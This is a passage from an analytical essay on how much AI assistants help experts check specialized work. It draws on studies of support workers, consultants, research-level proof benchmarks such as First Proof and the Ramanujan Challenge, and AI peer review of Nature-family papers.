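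The training data may partly explain this. The developers gave extra weight to chats by top performers, so the assistant mostly offered the best workers their own methods. Because of this overlap, an assistant that has learned from experts can pass their knowledge to novices while adding little to what experts already know.

A newer and larger experiment suggests the same, though it sorts workers by past performance rather than topics by rarity. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 support workers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, all with less than a year in the job. In early 2024, Alibaba randomly gave about half of them an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Access cut the time to identify the customer's problem by 8.2% but total chat time by only 1.1%. Customers came back with the same problem within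 three days just as often as before.

Among the 20% of workers with the lowest earlier ratings, Ni and colleagues estimate that chats became 5.9% shorter and ratings rose by 0.81 on a five-point scale. Among the top 20%, chats did not get shorter, ratings fell by 0.28, and slightly more customers returned with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how the top workers juggled several chats at once. They found no sign that its diagnoses were worse for these workers' customers.

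Some of these differences may be regression to the mean. People selected for unusually low ratings in one month tend to get better ratings the next month anyway, and people selected for unusually high ratings tend to get worse ones. In the bottom fifth, the average rating of workers with the assistant rose by 0.80, almost exactly the effect that the researchers attribute to it. The controls they list don't include a separate before-and-after change for each fifth, which would help account for this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for the same problem and found that productivity rose in the high-, middle- and low-skilled groups after the assistant arrived, with no strong sign of regression to the mean.

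In a later survey of Alibaba workers, 52% said they tended to follow the assistant on complex cases that required a look at the customer's history, and 28% said they did on simple cases. We would expect this if people rely more on an assistant when they are less sure of themselves, but it doesn't show whether the assistant helps them.

None of these comparisons isolates the case most important to the argument, a highly skilled person working on something unfamiliar. AI might help such a person only a little because they are skilled, or more because the work is unfamiliar. The comparison by personal exposure comes closest to this case and suggests a larger gain, but it averages over workers of all skill levels.

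### When assistance lowers accuracy

The losses among top workers can't happen in the model as it stands, because *a*(1 − *h*) is never negative. The model treats the reviewer as someone who works just as carefully as before and accepts every correct flag. In practice, an assistant that raises no objection may reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have kept looking. Let *d* be the share of errors that the reviewer would have found alone but overlooks because of the assistant. The gain is then

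$$a(1-h) - dh$$

With the numbers above, the gain on routine work disappears once *d* reaches 5%, because the reviewer had little to gain and much to lose. The threshold is 20% at the frontier and 34% on moderately rare work. So a small lapse in attention is enough to leave an expert worse off on familiar work. An assistant may also be more likely to cause such lapses when it is confidently wrong, and premise 1 implies that it will be wrong more often at the frontier.

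An experiment with management consultants shows how large the loss can be. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants realistic business tasks in 2023. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 finished about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better answers.

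The researchers also chose one task they expected to be too hard for GPT-4, a business problem that combined figures with interviews. It looked no harder to consultants than the kind of task GPT-4 did well.

| | Alone | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Rated coherence of answers | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

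The consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and gave answers that read better, but they were wrong more often. A study that timed the work without checking the answers would have reported a speedup of 18% to 30%. Saving time this way doesn't help a journal or a safety team, because someone will have to find the mistakes later.

The researchers picked this single task because they expected the model to fail, so the result shows that assistance can lower accuracy but not how often it does. The consultants were also producing answers rather than reviewing them, and GPT-4 is now far behind the leading models. Better models presumably fail on fewer tasks of this kind. A later section discusses whether people can recognize the tasks that models still fail.

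### The cost of false alarms

So far, the model has not included any harm from false alarms. A reviewer who takes flags seriously has to check each one, so false alarms take up her time even if she dismisses them all correctly.

Suppose that checking a flag takes *c* minutes, and that finding and confirming a real error unaided takes *s* minutes. If the assistant's precision is *p*, the reviewer checks on average 1/*p* flags for each real error, which costs *c*/*p* minutes. The flags save time only if this is less than *s*, or in other words if

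$$p > \frac{c}{s}$$

If finding an error unaided takes 60 minutes and checking a flag takes 10, the flags save time as long as more than 17% of them are correct. If checking takes 30 minutes, the threshold rises to 50%.

In the earlier example, an assistant raises twelve flags, eight of them correct. If each flag takes 10 minutes to check, the reviewer spends two hours confirming eight errors that would have taken eight hours to find. At 30 minutes each, she spends six hours and still saves two. At 45 minutes each, she spends nine hours, one more than she would have needed without the flags, although the assistant's precision has not changed.

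Customer support workers could check suggestions quickly. Alibaba's workers took six to eight seconds to accept or reject one, in chats that lasted almost eight minutes. The workers that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied followed only 38% of suggestions and still saved time. An assistant can often be wrong and still be useful if people can reject its bad suggestions at a glance. This is a strong reason not to assume that the time savings on rarer support topics will carry over to expert review.

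Checking a flag tends to take longer in specialized work because it is harder to do without understanding the whole work, as with the sixty-page proof described earlier. The reviewer often has no test to run or reference work to consult, and only a few colleagues could give her a second opinion. But errors in specialized work also take longer to find unaided, so the threshold rises only if the time to check a flag grows faster than the time to find an error. This happens when checking one step requires most of the understanding that a full review would.

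False alarms can also take longer to deal with than correct flags. A single counterexample confirms that a lemma is false, but to dismiss a mistaken objection the reviewer has to satisfy herself that the lemma is true. If a correct flag takes *c*₁ minutes to confirm and a false alarm takes *c*₂ minutes to dismiss, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{c_2}{s - c_1 + c_2}$$

If *s* is 60 minutes, *c*₁ is 10 and *c*₂ is 40, the assistant needs a precision of more than 44%. Assuming that every flag takes only 10 minutes to check, as the correct ones do, would put the threshold at 17%.

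There are exceptions. If an assistant reports that an inequality fails when *n* = 2, the reviewer can check that in a minute, even in a field with forty researchers. Developers can therefore make an assistant more useful without making it more accurate, by having it supply a counterexample or quote the two passages that contradict each other. Some flags on specialized work will always lack such evidence, particularly flags that an argument is incomplete.

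The time needed to check a flag also depends on whether the referee has already read the proof. If she has read all of it, she may need only a few minutes per flag, but the assistant hasn't saved her the reading. If she checks the flags first and hopes to skip the rest, each flag takes longer to check, and she has to trust that the unflagged pages are sound. The threshold applies only to this second way of working, in which a flag replaces a search, and not to a referee who must vouch for every page and so has to read them all.

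We can now add false alarms and checking time to the earlier model, using hypothetical figures for both. We again assume that each piece of work contains one error.

| Kind of work | False alarms per piece | Precision | Minutes per flag | Checking time per piece | Checking time per extra error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.5 | 66% | 2 | 3 minutes | about 1 hour |
| Moderately rare | 1 | 44% | 10 | 18 minutes | about 1¼ hours |
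| Frontier | 2 | 9% | 30 | 66 minutes | 11 hours |

The last column shows the checking time divided by the gain *a*(1 − *h*), which includes only errors that the reviewer would otherwise have missed. The assistant still finds twice as many of these at the frontier as on routine work, but each one takes an expert eleven hours of checking. That time may be worthwhile for a proof that other mathematicians plan to build on, but it still adds to the expert's workload. The flags would reduce the workload only if they replaced searches that took more than five and a half hours per error, which is possible for a long proof but not for most papers.

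With these figures, premise 2 is false for accuracy, but the argument's conclusion about time still holds, for a different reason. The assistant catches errors that the expert would have missed, but it saves few expert hours on frontier work because its flags there are often wrong and slow to check. Whether real frontier work resembles the bottom row depends on how precise the flags are and how long they take to check.

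## Checking research-level mathematical proofs

Mathematics is a good field for testing how well AI checks frontier work. Mathematicians can keep a proof private until a test is over, so no model can have learned the answer, and specialists can usually agree in the end on whether a proof is correct. In many other sciences, two competent reviewers can keep disagreeing about whether a criticism is fair.

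### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems its contributors have solved but not published. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) cites it as an independent assessment of leading systems on novel mathematics.

Anyone could try the first batch of ten problems, in February 2026, and nobody formally graded the answers. When the organizers tried the problems on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI spent a week on the same problems with an unreleased model. After feedback from mathematicians, it announced that at least six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. Other mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the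 six.

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organizers ran every test themselves and recruited 30 specialists to referee the results. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten problems from fields as far apart as computability theory and stochastic differential equations, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, contributors gave their problems to several leading models for up to 30 minutes, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. The organizers dropped one candidate problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result. They dropped another, at its author's request, after a model's search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed.

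Four AI systems then had 24 hours to solve the ten problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were *harnesses*, programs that call one or more models many times to plan, write and check a proof. The four systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because one harness failed on one problem for technical reasons. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection.

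On seven of the ten problems, at least one solution needed no more than minor revisions. No system made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem.

The systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published work. The discrete geometry problem was analogous to one whose solution its author had already published, and three systems succeeded by adapting his proof. This supports the first premise, though resemblance was not essential. On three other problems, systems found arguments that differed from the human ones, and one of these arguments impressed the referees.

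These results show how well AI writes proofs, which may not predict how well it checks them. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs, according to a study by Luong and colleagues. First Proof is useful here mainly as an example of the material expert reviewers now receive.

### What a skipped step costs the reader

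The referees repeatedly complained that AI solutions gave meticulous detail on routine steps but little on the hardest ones. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" without giving any. Others cited papers that did not contain the result.

Suppose a ten-page solution has nine pages of routine calculation and one sentence that asserts the key estimate. The referee checks the calculations at 15 minutes a page, which takes two and a quarter hours. She then spends eight hours on the sentence, because she has to find the missing argument herself or convince herself that there isn't one. An assistant that checked the routine pages perfectly would cover nine tenths of the text but save her about 22% of her time.

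The assistant could also correctly flag the unsupported sentence, but a specialist would probably notice the gap anyway. She needs to know whether the gap can be filled, because that can decide whether the solution needs minor revisions or has to be abandoned. If the assistant can't fill the gap, it can't show her which is the case.

Padding also removes a clue that referees use. Human authors often write the most about the steps they found hardest, which helps a referee guess where to check most carefully. In these solutions, though, the long passages were often the ones unlikely to contain errors.

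AI assistance is more promising for catching false citations. An assistant can search the cited paper for the claimed result, and if it finds nothing, the referee can confirm in a few minutes that the result isn't there. This takes little insight into the new proof, although the result may be hard to recognize if the cited paper states it in different notation or in a more general form.

The referees met for two days at Harvard. If all 30 worked on the solutions both days, they spent about 60 referee-days, or one and a half on each solution, none of which was longer than 12 pages. The referees were specialists whom the problems' authors had suggested, so few other people could have replaced them.

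### Penalizing wrong answers

An AI system can save referees time by not submitting proofs that are probably wrong. First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, introduced negative scores so that a system would do better to give no answer than an incorrect one (First Proof, 2026). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). An unanswered problem scored zero.

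If a correct proof earned exactly 1 and an incorrect one exactly −1, a system with probability *q* of being right would expect to score

$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

It should therefore submit a proof only if *q* is above one half. The rule works only if the system can estimate *q*.

| System | Solutions submitted | Correct | Read per correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (academic harness) | 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
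| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 10 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |
| MerLean (academic harness) | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Humanize (harness on an open-weight model) | 10 | 0 | – |

Only Siege declined any problems. It declined five, which halved the number of solutions to check, but two of the five it submitted were wrong. A referee therefore had slightly less reason to trust a Siege solution than one from GPT-6 Astra, which answered every problem. The numbers are small and the two systems use different models, so this is weak evidence about abstention in general. A better test would also grade the proofs that a system did not submit, to see whether those were the incorrect ones.

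The improvement since June is clearer. In the third batch, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second, although the problems were different. Every problem in the third batch had a correct solution from at least one system. This counts against any version of the argument in which AI remains unable to do frontier mathematics. It also means experts waste less time on wrong proofs if they choose the right system.

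Reviewers still have to read the correct proofs. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) scored exposition and attribution separately from correctness, and the solutions did worse on them. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

Astra's ten solutions cost $36 to produce. Thirty experts again met for two days, this time to grade 45 solutions, so by the same rough calculation, grading Astra's ten took about 13 expert days.

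### Splitting a proof into modules

A model can help with that reading by checking the proof first. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) built an automated checker on the principle that short arguments are easier to check than long ones. A computer can check proofs in a formal language such as Lean partly because each lemma states exactly what it assumes and concludes. Pseudo-formalization gives a proof the same structure but leaves it in ordinary mathematical English. It has four steps.

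1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules. Each module has premises, a conclusion, and an argument that leads from one to the other. The rewrite also records which modules depend on which, and it allows no circular dependencies. If a section begins "let *S* be a vector space", every module in that section inherits the premise. The model can then compare the rewrite with the original and repair any differences.
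2. The model checks each module separately. It sees the module and the statements of any earlier results that the module uses, but not their proofs. It assumes that those results are true and judges whether the argument establishes the conclusion.
3. The model reviews all the error reports together, drops trivial complaints such as typos, and gives a verdict or a list of errors. The user decides how strict it should be.
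4. The whole procedure runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set *S* could not contain both a number *d* and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in *S* had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set containing 1 and −2 has no such pair but includes both a positive and a negative number. The two statements might be pages apart in a long proof, but the rewrite put them in the same module, and the checker found the mismatch.

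Barkallah and colleagues also prove that the amount of text needed for each check need not grow with the length of the proof, as long as the proof splits into short modules without too many layers of nested assumptions. This is useful because models tend to do worse as their input gets longer. But the theorem assumes such a split is available. A proof that depends on a new method may contain one long step that nobody yet knows how to divide, and a model that can't analyze the step correctly could hide a gap when rewriting it.

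Repeating the check in step 4 catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Suppose a single run catches a given error 30% of the time and rejects a sound proof 5% of the time. If runs are independent, at least one of eight will catch the error 94% of the time, but at least one will also reject a sound proof 34% of the time.

### The same checkers on familiar and research material

Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with a plain AI judge, which reads the whole proof and lists its errors. Both methods used the same underlying model on each of three sets of proofs.

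The competition set has 200 AI-written solutions to 80 olympiad and Putnam problems, with every step labelled correct or incorrect. The second set has 100 mathematics papers posted to the preprint site arXiv from 2023 to 2025. Their authors later announced corrections to particular lemmas or theorems, which gives 109 known errors. The third set has 16 solutions from First Proof's second batch, in which the referees identified 24 errors.

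| Material | Errors found by plain judge | Errors found with modules | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition proofs | about 90% | about 90% | 28% fewer with modules |
| arXiv papers | roughly 60% | roughly 60%, but significantly more than the plain judge | several unmatched flags per paper for both, fewer with modules |
| First Proof solutions | 54% | 66% | precision 76% (plain) and 77% (modules) |

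The first two rows give results after up to eight runs, and the last row after one. The arXiv percentages are rough, but Barkallah and colleagues report that the modular checker found significantly more of the arXiv errors than the plain judge did. Both methods missed about a tenth of the errors in competition proofs and about four tenths in research papers. The two sets differ in more than novelty, so this gap is not clear support for the first premise.

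Research papers are much longer than competition solutions. Splitting them into short modules helped more on research papers than on competition proofs, which suggests that length matters. But the modular checker still missed about 40% of the errors, more than we would expect if length were the only problem. Either something else also makes research papers harder to check, or the model lost important details when it split them up.

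The First Proof solutions help separate these explanations because they were limited to 12 pages. Barkallah and colleagues also used a stronger model on them, GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5.4 mini, and let it search the web for definitions and cited results. Even so, the plain judge found only 54% of the errors and the modular checker 66%, so length probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

However, the scoring was stricter in this set than in the arXiv set, because a flag had to give the right reason for the error rather than just its location. This set is also so small that the difference between the two methods is about three errors.

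The arXiv results rely on incomplete labels, because authors disclose only the errors they know about. A flag that matches no disclosed error may still be correct, so true precision could be higher than measured. Recall is less affected because it counts only known errors, but those errors may not be typical. Authors missed them when they first posted the paper, so they may be subtler than average, which would make research papers look too hard for AI. However, the corrected versions are public, and the model may have seen some of them in training, which would make the papers look too easy.

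The First Proof set has a different bias. Barkallah and colleagues left out one of the four systems because its solutions had so many errors. From the rest, they kept only solutions that the referees unanimously judged either essentially flawless or in need of major revisions. This made the labels reliable but removed the solutions on which experts disagreed, which are often the ones where an editor would most want another opinion.

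Repeating the check found few additional First Proof errors. The plain judge's recall barely rose with more runs, and the modular checker's rose only from 66% to 71%. If the plain judge had missed each error independently with probability 46%, two runs would together have found 79% of them. Most of the errors the model missed were ones it missed in every run. An editor who gets a clean report on a new proof therefore gains little by running the same assistant again.

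### How many flags are correct

The previous section assumed that an assistant's flags on frontier work would have a precision of 9%. On First Proof, the modular checker's precision was 77%. It correctly flagged about 16 errors and raised about five false alarms across 16 solutions. If these figures held for proofs in general, a referee would have good reason to look at the flags.

But precision depends on how many errors there are to find, and 13 of the 16 solutions were flawed. Suppose only one proof in ten were flawed, and the checker still raised about 0.3 false alarms per proof and found about 1.2 errors in each flawed one. Its precision would fall to about 28%. As AI systems write better proofs, a larger share of the same checker's flags will be wrong.

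The arXiv papers were closer to the earlier assumption. They averaged about 1.1 known errors each, and the checkers found about 60% of them. If a checker also raised three unmatched flags per paper, about 18% of its flags would match a known error. The false-alarm threshold also depends on how long each flag takes to check, which these experiments don't show because they involved no human reviewers.

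### The Ramanujan Challenge

A larger test compared AI verdicts with those of experts who had more submissions to grade than they could comfortably read. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (*Ramanujan Challenge Results*, 2026) ran a public competition in July and August 2026 with ten problems about formulas for mathematical constants such as π. They had unpublished proofs for eight, and the other two were open conjectures. The 228 submissions contained 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code.

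The organizers built a pipeline to help with grading. It first runs each program and records whether it works. One model call then summarizes the written proof and lists possible problems, and another does the same for the code. A third call compares the two summaries and lists any conflicts. A person or a model can then use this material to reach a verdict of correct, partial, or major issues.

Sorani and colleagues tested three smaller models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) as judges on 137 submissions to the eight problems with known proofs.

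| | Written proofs, without pipeline | Written proofs, with pipeline | Code, without pipeline | Code, with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Wrongly judged correct | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

The pipeline helped with code, but the starting point was very low. A judge that labeled every program "partial" would also have agreed with the experts 54.2% of the time. One reason the pipeline helped, plausibly, is that it could run the programs and show the judge the results.

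The pipeline mostly made the judges stricter on written proofs, where there was nothing to run. They accepted fewer flawed proofs, but they also failed to accept 35.8% of correct proofs, up from 28.4%. Overall agreement fell by about 12 verdicts out of 411. The drop may be due to chance, although agreement fell for all three models.

We can use these error rates to estimate what would have happened if the experts had read only the proofs that an AI judge accepted.

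| | No screen | AI judge | AI judge with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs the experts read | 137 | about 48 | about 41 |
| Correct proofs among them | 54 | about 39 | about 35 |
| Correct proofs lost | 0 | about 15 | about 19 |

A plain AI judge would have saved the experts about two thirds of the reading, but it would have rejected more than a quarter of the correct proofs. Adding the pipeline would have saved them from reading seven more proofs and rejected about four more correct ones. Those losses might be acceptable to someone looking for any valid proof of a formula, but they would be hard to defend in a competition or at a journal, where each rejected author has a claim to a fair reading.

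The experts evaluated every proof and program in full rather than using the AI to screen them. They used the summaries as a cross-check, paying special attention to any problems listed, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help them work through gaps in derivations. The summaries may have made the experts' verdicts more accurate, but they didn't reduce the amount of reading. The pipeline's stated purpose was to reduce human time, but the main text reports how many tokens the models processed and not how many hours the reviewers spent.

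The summaries also weaken the comparison between AI and human verdicts. The experts read these AI-written lists of problems before deciding, so some of their agreement with the AI verdicts may come from those lists. The summaries came from different models than the ones being tested, which reduces this risk, but models often make similar mistakes. Only one person graded each part of a submission, so some disagreements may be human errors, and we can't estimate how often two experts would have agreed.

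### Screening 700 Erdős problems

The Ramanujan organizers already had proofs to compare with most submissions, but reviewers of open problems have none. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that used AI to work through 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in a public database. The project used an AI filter to select which candidate answers human experts would see, and it classed 13 of the problems as addressed.

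Some of the contributions involved answers that were already in the literature, so the 1.9% is not a success rate on unsolved mathematics. "Open" in the database means roughly that nobody has reported a solution to its curator, Bloom. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that Erdős's questions are scattered across many disorganized sources, and that project found significant partial progress on ten of them in existing papers. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques, but there are important exceptions, such as the unit distance conjecture, which many mathematicians had worked on.

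How much expert time the filter saved depends on how many candidates it let through, which the figures of 700 and 13 don't show. If it passed 50, the experts read about four candidates for each problem addressed and avoided reading up to 650. If it passed 200, they read about 15 candidates for each problem addressed and avoided reading up to 500. As with DeepMind's screen, the filter would have saved less time if it mostly removed easy cases.

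Besides looking for errors in the proofs that passed the filter, experts had to decide whether a correct proof answered the question Erdős meant to ask and whether someone had already published the result. Searching old papers in several languages may take an expert longer than checking a two-page argument. A filter can also discard correct solutions, and nobody will find out unless an expert reads a sample of the rejected ones.

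### Machine-checked proof

If an AI system writes its proof in Lean, a small trusted program can check every step, so the expert has to read only the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions. Novel proofs are then no harder to check than familiar ones. This kind of checking could save more expert time than any of the assistants described above, especially on long proofs.

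A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-writing agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, it settled nine of them, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of those as unambiguously resolved. In one of the others, "density" could have several meanings, and the agent had disproved one version of the question and proved another. The organizers of the Ramanujan Challenge evaluated four Lean solutions to one of the open conjectures, and two of them misstated the theorem they were supposed to prove. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with complete Lean proofs, but that as of October 10 nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

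Lean also covers only part of research mathematics. Many fields lack the formal definitions that a new theorem would need, and translating a research proof can take experts months or years, even with AI help. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 formal conjectures based on difficult Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra settled 3%, and the other four systems settled none. Some failures may come from the difficulty of writing in Lean, since a system can find a correct argument but fail to formalize it.

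## Reviewing papers in specialized sciences

Lean can check a mathematical proof, but in most sciences no program can determine whether a referee is right that, say, a sample is too small. The best available check is the opinion of other specialists. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the study mentioned earlier in which 45 scientists judged criticisms of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, collected thousands of such opinions. It provides some of the strongest evidence against the claim that AI helps least with specialized work, but also some evidence for it.

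### Rating criticisms one at a time

Earlier studies mostly tested whether an AI's overall verdict on a paper matched the human verdict. That is a weak test because human reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers independently, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two reviewers can also reach the same verdict for different reasons.

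The researchers therefore split each review into single criticisms. They took 82 papers in 27 subject categories, from optics to plant science, along with the journals' published reviews of the first submitted version. Three AI models reviewed the same version. Each could open the supplementary files and code, run programs, search the web and raise at most five criticisms. Scientists from the matching subfields then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 human and AI criticisms, answering up to three questions about each.

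1. *Correctness:* Is the main point right and clearly stated? If the scientist had any doubt, the answer was no.
2. *Significance:* If the criticism is correct, is it significant (2 points), marginally significant (1) or not significant (0)?
3. *Evidence:* If it is correct and at least marginally significant, does the reviewer support it well enough?

A criticism counted as "fully positive" if it was correct, earned 2 points for significance and had enough evidence. For example, a correct note about a typo would fail on significance. A serious worry about contaminated samples would fail on correctness if the paper had already ruled out contamination.

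The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The table gives averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
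| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the best human on the last measure by about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 3 to 20). The other two models were statistically tied with the best human, and all three beat the worst human. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2 at least as good as the best human in 49% of cases and at least as good as the worst in 73%.

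These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the first premise, in which AI has little skill outside familiar subjects. Journal editors had chosen the human reviewers, and the judges were specialists in the field.

### Where GPT-5.2's lead comes from

GPT-5.2 was wrong or unclear in about 14% of its criticisms, compared with 8% for the best human. It made up for this by raising significant points more often, as the scientists rated 68% of its correct criticisms as significant, compared with 53% of the best humans'.

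The instructions may explain part of this gap. The researchers told the models to report only major problems, whereas human referees could also list typos and missing references. One human review contained 72 separate points.

A percentage also doesn't show how many useful criticisms each review contains. The scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to criticisms from the best human reviewers and 259 to those from GPT-5.2. A typical review by the best human had about five criticisms rated fully positive, and one by GPT-5.2 had between two and three. Authors who want to know everything seriously wrong with their paper would learn more from the human review, though an editor who reads only the first few comments might prefer the AI's.

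GPT-5.2's lead also rests on ratings of significance, which specialists found hardest to agree about. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its significance only 60% of the time. They could usually tell from the format which reviews came from AI, and this may have biased them in either direction. On the other hand, the scientists named the best human reviewer after rating the criticisms, so a reviewer who happened to get generous ratings was more likely to be chosen, which made the human benchmark harder to beat.

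### How much an AI review adds

In this study, 26% of AI criticisms matched nothing in any human review of the same paper. The scientists judged 82% of these unmatched criticisms correct and 48% fully positive. An AI review contained 4.2 criticisms on average, so the number of new, fully positive criticisms per AI review was roughly

$$4.2 \times 0.26 \times 0.48 \approx 0.5$$

One AI review would add a valuable new point for about half of the papers. Most of the papers already had about three human reviewers, so a single referee working with the AI would probably gain more.

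An editor who replaced the human panel with the three AI reviewers would lose about two fifths of the panel's best points. One AI review covered 36% of the fully positive human criticisms, and all three together covered 59%. A second AI reviewer also adds less than a second human, because AI reviewers repeat each other more often. Two criticisms from different models made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two criticisms from different people.

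The scientists made about 3,900 sets of ratings in 469 hours, or one every seven minutes, which gives a rough idea of how long such criticisms take to check. At GPT-5.2's rate of 86% correct, checking would take about eight and a half minutes per correct criticism, compared with about five and a half hours in the hypothetical frontier case described earlier.

But seven minutes per criticism is probably too low for a referee. The scientists spent a little over four hours on each paper, including the time needed to understand it, and covered dozens of criticisms. A referee with only five AI criticisms would still need to understand the paper. If that took up nearly all of the four hours, she would spend an average of about 50 minutes per criticism.

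### What is normal in a field

The scientists could also comment in their own words. The researchers sorted 260 remarks about the AI reviewers' weaknesses into 16 types. In the most common type, with 54 remarks, scientists complained that an AI reviewer had treated normal practice in the field as a flaw. Another 46 remarks were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

In one case, GPT-5.2 reviewed a particle physics paper from CERN and objected that outsiders could not reproduce the analysis because the authors had not published the exact settings they took from simulations. The expert agreed that these details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because CERN teams keep such material internal and journals don't expect them to release it.

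In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an ecology paper that projected how farming would affect biodiversity worldwide. Factors such as crop yield explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in the paper's data, which the AI considered too little to support global projections. An ecologist would consider 36% impressive, and the expert replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!"

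A model could learn the conventions in these examples, which bears on the earlier suggestion that AI would struggle with conventions nobody has written down. Published papers show what particle physicists usually release. In the ecology case, Claude conceded that low figures are common in analyses of this kind but still treated them as a serious flaw, so more training data about ecology might not have changed its criticism.

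The expert's reply also doesn't fully answer that criticism. Explaining 36% of the variation may be good for ecology, but some of the paper's models explained only 5%, and its projections included species losses of up to 89%. An outsider can fairly ask whether these models support those projections, even if everyone in the field works this way. Raters from the same field may overlook the same problems, so some of the 54 remarks may describe reasonable challenges to a convention rather than ignorance of it.

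In a third type of weakness, found in 37 remarks, an AI reviewer claimed that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper gave an equation for the correction and several lines of explanation. The researchers attribute such errors to the way the agents condense earlier material when their context window fills up. This has little to do with specialized knowledge and could also happen with a long routine report.

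The scientists also made 132 remarks about strengths, including 27 that praised an AI reviewer's technical knowledge of a field. Another 28 praised the AI reviewers for reading the submitted code. On a physics paper about neural networks, GPT-5.2 compared the main equation with the authors' program and noticed that readers could not tell which of two versions the authors had used. The expert was impressed and said they rarely checked code because it takes so long. These remarks were optional, so the counts don't measure how often each strength or weakness occurred.

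### No routine papers for comparison

Every paper in the study was specialized, so the study can't test the first premise, that AI reviewers do worse on specialized work than on routine work. The main results also pool all 27 subject categories, so they don't compare niche subjects with widely studied ones.

In the researchers' statistical model, differences between papers accounted for about a quarter of the variation in correctness ratings. But most papers had only one rater, so a difficult field and a strict rater would look the same in these data.

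The sample also leaves out the papers that most need a good referee. Editors eventually published all 82, so few are likely to have had a flaw that nobody could repair. Some of the papers may also have been in the models' training data, since they came out between January 2020 and October 2025 and their early versions and human reviews were public. The researchers blocked the publishers' sites during web searches, but this could not remove anything a model had already learned. Comparing papers published before and after each model's training ended would help show how much this matters.

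Nobody used the AI criticisms to write a review, so the study measures how well AI reviews papers alone, not how accurately or quickly a referee works with its help.

### Newer models on the same papers

Repeating this study for every new model would be expensive, so the researchers built PeerReview Bench, an automatic test that uses 78 of the papers. Its precision score is the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that another AI judges fully positive. Its recall score is the share of fully positive human criticisms that the AI reviewer also raises.

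| AI reviewer | Maximum criticisms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 89% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 94% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 95% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 75% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 71% | 39% |

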